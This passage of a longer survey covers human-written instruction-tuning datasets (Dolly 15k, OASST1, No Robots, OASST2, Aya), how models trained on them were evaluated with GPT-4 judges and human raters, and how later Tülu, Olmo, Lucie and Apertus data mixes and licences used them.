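Some individual scores also changed a lot, which the averages don't show. Training on Dolly 15k cut the reasoning score from 39.3 to 28.4. OASST1 covers 35 languages, but training on it lowered the multilingual score from 43.2 to 33.4, while Dolly 15k, which is almost entirely English, raised it to 46.5. This is probably because the multilingual test supplies a passage containing the answer, and Databricks' employees wrote many examples of that kind, while OpenAssistant's volunteers seldom did.

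The human mix did well mostly because of its academic parts, which made up 80% of the examples. The worked reasoning examples alone raised the mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.0. But the mix scored much lower on AlpacaEval than OASST1 by itself, probably because FLAN V2's answers average only 31 tokens.

### Did the judge just like long answers?

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's AlpacaEval score and the average number of different tokens in its answers, so length and variety of vocabulary could predict nearly the whole ranking without anyone checking whether the answers were right. They did not believe that GPT-4, the judge, was merely counting tokens, and the correlation can't show that it was, since good explanations are often longer than poor ones. Length in the training data is also an imperfect guide to the score, because GPT4-Alpaca beat OASST1 with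 shorter answers. In that case, GPT-4 may have favoured a style close to its own.

OASST1 might have had another advantage, because 188 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts came from OpenAssistant. But the OASST1 model would still have scored higher than the Dolly model without those prompts. Even if it won on all 188, it also won on about 45% of the other 617, and the Dolly model could have won on at most 18% of those.

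Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students to assess answers to 332 instructions. GPT-4, as judge, had ranked the 7-billion-parameter Tülu model above a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mix. The human raters more often found the larger model's answers acceptable, meaning that they did what the prompt asked and had no significant errors. The raters also saw a large benefit from adding GPT data when model size stayed the same, so that benefit was not an artifact of using GPT-4 as the judge. They did not compare the Dolly and OASST1 models, so it remains unclear how much of that 44-point gap reflected real quality.

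The models also differed on a test that did not involve the judge. When Wang and colleagues prompted them to produce hateful text about various groups, the base model did so 82.6% of the time, the Dolly model 78.9% and the OASST1 model 5.2%. OpenAssistant had given its volunteers long guidelines on harmful content, which may well explain the OASST1 result. But the effect was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter version, which produced hateful text 39.2% of the time. When the larger model was trained on the human mix, the figure was 76.9%, even though that mix contained all of OASST1.

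The base model mattered at least as much as the choice of data. Trained on the larger mix, Pythia averaged 26.2 and a LLaMA model of about the same size averaged 38.3. This counts against Databricks' argument for Dolly 1.0, that a small, focused set of examples might matter more than a better base model. It also helps explain why Dolly 2.0 and OpenAssistant's Pythia model performed so modestly. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 13-billion-parameter experiment with Llama 2, Meta's next base model, the average rose from 45.2 to 52.9, a larger gain than the GPT data had produced.

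### Guanaco

The best-known result for OASST1 came in May 2023 from Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, a paper on cheaper fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory. QLoRA does it in less than 48, which fits on one professional GPU. It stores the base model's weights with only four bits each, leaves them unchanged, and trains small additional matrices instead. For a layer with input *X* and weights *W*, the output becomes

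$$Y = XW + s\,X L_1 L_2$$

where *s* is a fixed scale and training changes only *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub>. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 64, the two new matrices together have about one million.

Dettmers and colleagues chose the top-ranked reply at each level of every OASST1 tree, which gave them about 9,000 conversations. They used SFT alone and trained on the users' messages as well as the replies. They called the models Guanaco and tested them on the 80 prompts that LMSYS had written for Vicuna. GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten, and a model's result is its total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

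| Fine-tuning data for LLaMA-65B | Vicuna test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.4 |
| OASST1 subset (Guanaco) | 99.3% | 62.2 |
| Alpaca | 70.7% | 62.5 |
| FLAN v2 | 48.4% | 63.9 |

Alpaca has nearly six times as many examples as the OASST1 subset, and the FLAN v2 sample had about 450,000. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that data quality matters far more than quantity. Their results show that a small set of conversations can teach a model to chat better than a large set of academic tasks can, although models trained on FLAN v2, which did worst on the chat test, did best on MMLU. The effect of quality is harder to isolate, because the datasets also differ in subject, format and answer length.

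The 99.3% figure is much less certain than it looks. The margin of error was 4.4 percentage points, and GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer came first. Guanaco scored 101.9% when its answer preceded ChatGPT's and 96.7% when it followed, and 99.3% is the mean of the two. LMSYS had itself described the test as "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". Dettmers and colleagues pointed out that nobody had defined what a score of eight out of ten means, and recommended comparing answers directly instead.

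The QLoRA paper also reports head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4 and by people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The human raters also preferred Guanaco to ChatGPT on the 80 prompts, by 107 Elo points, so the result didn't depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. But they ranked the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion parameters, level with the 33-billion-parameter version and above the 13-billion-parameter one, while GPT-4 ranked it last of the eight systems. GPT-4 and the human majority agreed only weakly on individual answers. On 953 prompts from OpenAssistant, which might have favored Guanaco because it was trained on OpenAssistant data, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly higher. The paper's abstract describes chatbot benchmarks of the time as "not trustworthy" for measuring how good a chatbot was.

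Dettmers and colleagues described Guanaco as the only top model in their comparison that did not depend on proprietary data, though OASST1 may contain some undeclared ChatGPT answers. When they asked Guanaco for the time, its reply included "as an AI language model", a phrase familiar from ChatGPT. Volunteers may have pasted the phrase from ChatGPT, but they may also have written it themselves, because the guidelines told them to explain on risky subjects that the assistant was a language model.

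Guanaco had no more factual knowledge than LLaMA, its base model. Its MMLU score was 1.2 points lower, and its wrong answers were still fluent. When asked for the birth year of the singer who popularised "I'll Keep the Lovelight Burning", it confidently gave the birth year of the wrong singer, Al Jolson.

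## Late 2023 to 2026: No Robots, later human-written datasets and their place in training

In November 2023, Hugging Face published No Robots, a set of 10,000 English demonstrations, most of them single exchanges. Databricks had relied on employees and OpenAssistant on volunteers, but Hugging Face paid professionals, commissioning the demonstrations from a data vendor. According to the *Dataset Card for No Robots*, skilled annotators wrote them all.

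Hugging Face took the mix of tasks in No Robots almost directly from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had found that 45.6% of customers' prompts asked for generation, and 4,560 of the 10,000 examples in No Robots are generation tasks. The other counts also match, except that No Robots has ten extra chat examples and replaces the category "other" with 350 coding examples. The mix therefore reflects what GPT-3's customers wanted in early 2022 or before. Only 3.5% of the examples are coding tasks, and there is no category for mathematics.

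Some examples include a system message, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. One describes Bunny, a timid chatbot that stutters and is unsure of its answers. The user asks when the Library of Alexandria burned down and who founded Coca-Cola, and the annotator answers both questions in character. A model can learn from such examples to keep up a role over several turns, which it can't learn from the single exchanges in Dolly 15k.

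Hugging Face described the purchase in *non-commercial license*, a discussion on the dataset's page. It had listed possible vendors named in papers by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It then told the vendor it chose what mix of tasks it wanted and ruled out any text written by a language model.

How the annotators worked is much less clear. Hugging Face left most of the dataset's documentation blank, including the fields for the annotation process, the annotators' identities and possible biases. In *Additional information detailing the creation of the dataset*, a user named davodavo, who wanted to repeat the procedure for a language with little data, asked how the prompts were chosen and what quality controls there were. The dataset card covers neither point. OpenAssistant's data may be more uneven, but its guidelines are public, which makes its method easier to copy.

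### Objections to the licence

No Robots has a NonCommercial licence, and several users asked Hugging Face to change it. The company replied that it would have preferred a permissive licence too, but the vendor had made the NonCommercial licence a condition of publication. The vendor had also asked to remain anonymous.

One user commented that they had come to report "numerous errors" in the dataset but decided not to because the licence made it useless to them. The comment gives no examples, so it is poor evidence of how common errors are. It does suggest that the licence discouraged corrections, since people who can't use a dataset have little reason to repair it. Dolly 15k allowed commercial use, and Argilla's users corrected several hundred of its records.

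Hugging Face suggested testing models trained on No Robots with AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn dialogues. Both use a model such as GPT-4 as the judge. Hugging Face warned that these judges favour models trained on GPT output, so No Robots might appear worse than synthetic data, and it recommended human evaluation as well. The concern is reasonable, but this bias wouldn't explain every low score, since human raters in Wang and colleagues' study also saw a large benefit from adding GPT data.

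### OASST2 and the Aya Dataset

OpenAssistant's second and last dataset, OASST2, includes contributions up to 5 November 2023. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists 208,584 messages, about 47,000 more than OASST1. The description of the project's code, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant*, now begins with a notice that the project is finished.

OASST1 grew by about 13,000 messages a week between mid-January and mid-April 2023, then by only about 1,600 a week until November. But the remaining volunteers completed more of the conversations that others had started. The file that OpenAssistant suggests for most training grew by about half, from 88,838 messages to 135,174, while the number of prompts waiting in the lottery fell from 52,159 to 44,550.

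The balance of languages improved a little. English fell from about 45% of all messages to 41%, and Spanish from 27% to 23%. Slovak rose from 19 messages to 410, but none of these are in the suggested training file. That file covers 28 languages, and ten of them have fewer than 100 messages each.

Singh and colleagues addressed the language problem more directly with the Aya Dataset (2024). Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, built a website where people wrote prompts and answers in their own languages. The dataset has about 202,000 examples. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a report on a French language model, lists about 10,200 of them in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish combined. About 95% of Aya is therefore in other languages, whereas English and Spanish together make up most of OASST2.

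| Dataset | Publisher and authors | Size | How people wrote it | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 15k (April 2023) | Databricks; Conover and colleagues | About 15,000 records | Employees, partly through a contest | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| OASST1 (April 2023) | OpenAssistant; Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues | 88,838 messages in 10,364 trees | Volunteers on a public website | Apache 2.0 |
| No Robots (November 2023) | Hugging Face; Rajani and colleagues | 10,000 examples | Paid annotators at an unnamed vendor | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
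| OASST2 (December 2023) | OpenAssistant | 135,174 messages in 13,854 trees | Volunteers on the same website | Apache 2.0 |
| Aya Dataset (2024) | Cohere For AI; Singh and colleagues | About 202,000 examples | Contributors writing in their own languages | Apache 2.0 |

The OpenAssistant sizes in the table are for the suggested training files.

Even widely spoken languages such as French still had few human-written demonstrations in 2025. When the French company LINAGORA and its partners assembled human-written material for the Lucie language model, they found 1,422 French examples in Aya, 1,223 in OASST1 and 394 in a set of questions and answers about French higher education. Their largest source of general French demonstrations was a machine translation of Dolly 15k, with 15,015 examples.

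### What later data mixes kept

The Tülu models show how developers used these datasets once they had many more to choose from. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the mix of 326,154 examples used to train Tülu 2. The mix includes 7,708 examples from OASST1, each the highest-rated path through a conversation tree. OpenAI's models generated the answers in about two-thirds of the mix.

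Ivison and colleagues dropped Dolly 15k because it performed poorly in the experiments for the first Tülu. It had trailed OASST1 on average there only because of its AlpacaEval score, so they may have dropped it because of how the model judge scored answers.

The new mix raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 47.8 to 54.2, but it raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score only from 71.5 to 72.4. Ivison and colleagues suggested that the quality of instruction data may matter less as models grow. If so, a few thousand carefully written demonstrations would also make less difference to a large model than to a small one.

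A year later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) reviewed public datasets again in *Tülu 3*. They chose OASST1 for its general chat, No Robots (which Lambert had also worked on) for its range of open-ended tasks, and Aya for its languages. They generally kept answers written by people or by strong models such as GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o rewrite answers from weaker models.

The three human-written sets supplied about 12% of Tülu 3's 939,344 SFT examples, most of it from Aya. Mathematics made up 36% and programming 15%. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write many of these examples, and used random descriptions of imaginary people to make the problems more varied. No Robots could contribute very little mathematics or programming, because its mix of tasks came from a time when few customers asked for either.

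The table shows how much of several SFT mixes came from OASST1 and Aya. Olmo 3 is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also develops Tülu. Its figures come from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the model's fine-tuning data.

| SFT data mix | Total examples | From OASST1 | From Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 (2023) | 326,154 | 7,708 (2.4%) | – |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,344 | 7,132 (0.8%) | 100,000 (10.6%) |
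| Lucie, human-data version (2025) | 214,512 | 38,337 (17.9%) | 10,199 (4.8%) |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | About 2.1 million | 7,132 (0.3%) | 99,987 (4.8%) |

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use the same number of OpenAssistant examples, although the rest of the mix more than doubled. Lambert and colleagues took their examples from OASST1, even though OASST2 had been available for almost a year and was about 50% larger. LINAGORA also used OASST1. Developers often start from a mix that someone else has already cleaned, which keeps the older dataset in use. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a paper on models for Egyptian Arabic, combines the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 mixes and so includes OASST1, No Robots and Aya.

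It is hard to tell how much the human-written sets still contribute, because Lambert and colleagues didn't test removing OASST1, No Robots or Aya. In their main data experiments, they removed other parts of the mix one at a time. Without WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 60.1 to 58.9 and its AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 7.5.

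Synthetic answers have a practical advantage in these mixes because developers can replace them when a better model appears. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 had GPT-4.1 rewrite answers that had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Updating the work of OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers would be much harder, unless developers gave the volunteers' prompts to a model.

### Human prompts with model-written answers

After SFT, Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For DPO, they reused all 7,132 OASST1 prompts, all 9,500 No Robots prompts and 32,210 Aya prompts, but language models wrote the answers. For No Robots, people had written both the prompts and the answers used in SFT.

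There is some evidence that human-written prompts are valuable even without human answers. *Magpie* is a family of synthetic datasets in which a language model wrote both the instructions and the answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with human-written instructions that openly available models answered. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models all performed better after training on the human-written instructions than on Magpie.

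The paper attributes the advantage to the instructions, since models wrote the answers in both cases. That is plausible, because a model asked to invent questions tends to repeat the same kinds. Lambert and colleagues used their imaginary people to counter this tendency. But the experiment doesn't test one of the original arguments for Dolly and OpenAssistant, that people write better answers than models do.

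### The two versions of Lucie

Lucie comes closer to such a test, because LINAGORA and its partners fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model in two ways. One version used only demonstrations written by people or made by inserting existing academic data into templates. The other used mostly synthetic data, including a million examples from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection. LINAGORA released the first version to show that developers could train an assistant without depending on another company's model.

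| | Human-data version | Mostly synthetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Total examples | 214,512 | 1,384,420 |
| Synthetic examples | None intended | 1,278,504 |
| Dolly 15k, with translations | 60,060 | None |
| OASST1 | 38,337 | None |
| Aya | 10,199 | None |
| FLAN v2 | 78,580 | 78,580 |
| Dedicated synthetic mathematics problems | None | 199,918 |

The largest difference was in school mathematics. The base model correctly answered 23.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test. The mostly synthetic version scored nearly 20 points higher than both the base model and the human-data version. In French and other European languages, the two fine-tuned versions were roughly equal, although only about 6% of the synthetic version's data was in French.

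The mathematics result is weak evidence about whether people or models write better answers. The synthetic mix was more than six times as large as the human mix and included about 200,000 dedicated mathematics problems, while the human mix had no comparable set. A fair test would give people and models the same prompts and train the same base model on equal numbers of answers from each.

Three-quarters of the Dolly examples in the human data were machine translations, and LINAGORA acknowledged that the data might also contain some synthetic text. It removed answers containing names such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Open Assistant", partly so that Lucie wouldn't introduce itself as another model. This filter has the same weakness as OpenAssistant's search for typical ChatGPT phrases.

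The human-data version did better at one task, finding a sentence hidden in a long text. It could still do this in texts of 32,000 tokens, as the base model could, while the synthetic version's limit fell to about 22,000. LINAGORA suspected this was because the synthetic version had trained for longer on short examples. An earlier synthetic version, with about a quarter as much data, had kept the 32,000-token limit, which supports this explanation.

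### Restrictions behind the licences

Human-written answers had another advantage in 2023, because no model provider's terms applied to them. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025) suggests how unusual this is. The audit traced 3,717 text datasets used for fine-tuning back to their original sources. Only 25% of the datasets, holding 21% of the tokens, had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the tokens carried some restriction from either the dataset's own licence or its sources' terms.

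For text, the restriction often came from the terms of OpenAI or another company whose model had generated part of the data. Someone who downloads such a dataset may see a permissive licence, or none, and never learn about those terms. Longpre and colleagues found this kind of mismatch for 79% of the tokens.

The 99.8% figure makes the restrictions seem more severe than they are. It counts tokens, so a few very large datasets can dominate it. The audit also puts rules against building competing models in the same category as non-commercial restrictions, although OpenAI's terms allow customers to use its output commercially in other ways. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the enforceability of many of these restrictions remains an open question.

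Developers who want to avoid the problem have to trace the sources themselves. Lambert and colleagues did this for Tülu 3 and excluded the ShareGPT conversations because the people who posted them had never agreed to their use in training. They also removed part of another dataset that contained ShareGPT material. Tülu 2 had used 114,046 ShareGPT examples a year earlier.

### Whether a data licence binds the model

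A user of No Robots asked Hugging Face whether a model trained on it would have to be non-commercial too. The person who replied said they weren't a lawyer, but that most people so far had considered a model's licence independent of the licences on its training data.

If a trained model isn't legally an adaptation of the texts, their licence conditions don't pass to it. But a developer also has to copy the texts to train on them, and a NonCommercial licence permits copying only for non-commercial purposes. For commercial training, a company would need another legal basis, such as an exception in copyright law, which varies by country.

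Developers have differed on which licences they accept. Lambert and colleagues accepted only datasets with "clear and correct licenses", but they did not require those licences to be permissive, and they used the whole training portion of No Robots. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute, so the NonCommercial condition may have worried it less than it would a company. For its next base models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 followed the Tülu 3 method with more emphasis on permissively licensed data.

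The Swiss developers of Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, took the strictest approach. According to *Apertus* (2025), they excluded fine-tuning datasets with NonCommercial, ShareAlike or unclear licences. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the October 2026 version, extends the same requirements to images and audio. This rule allows OASST1, OASST2 and Aya but excludes No Robots. It also excludes Dolly 15k, even though Databricks created it specifically for commercial use.
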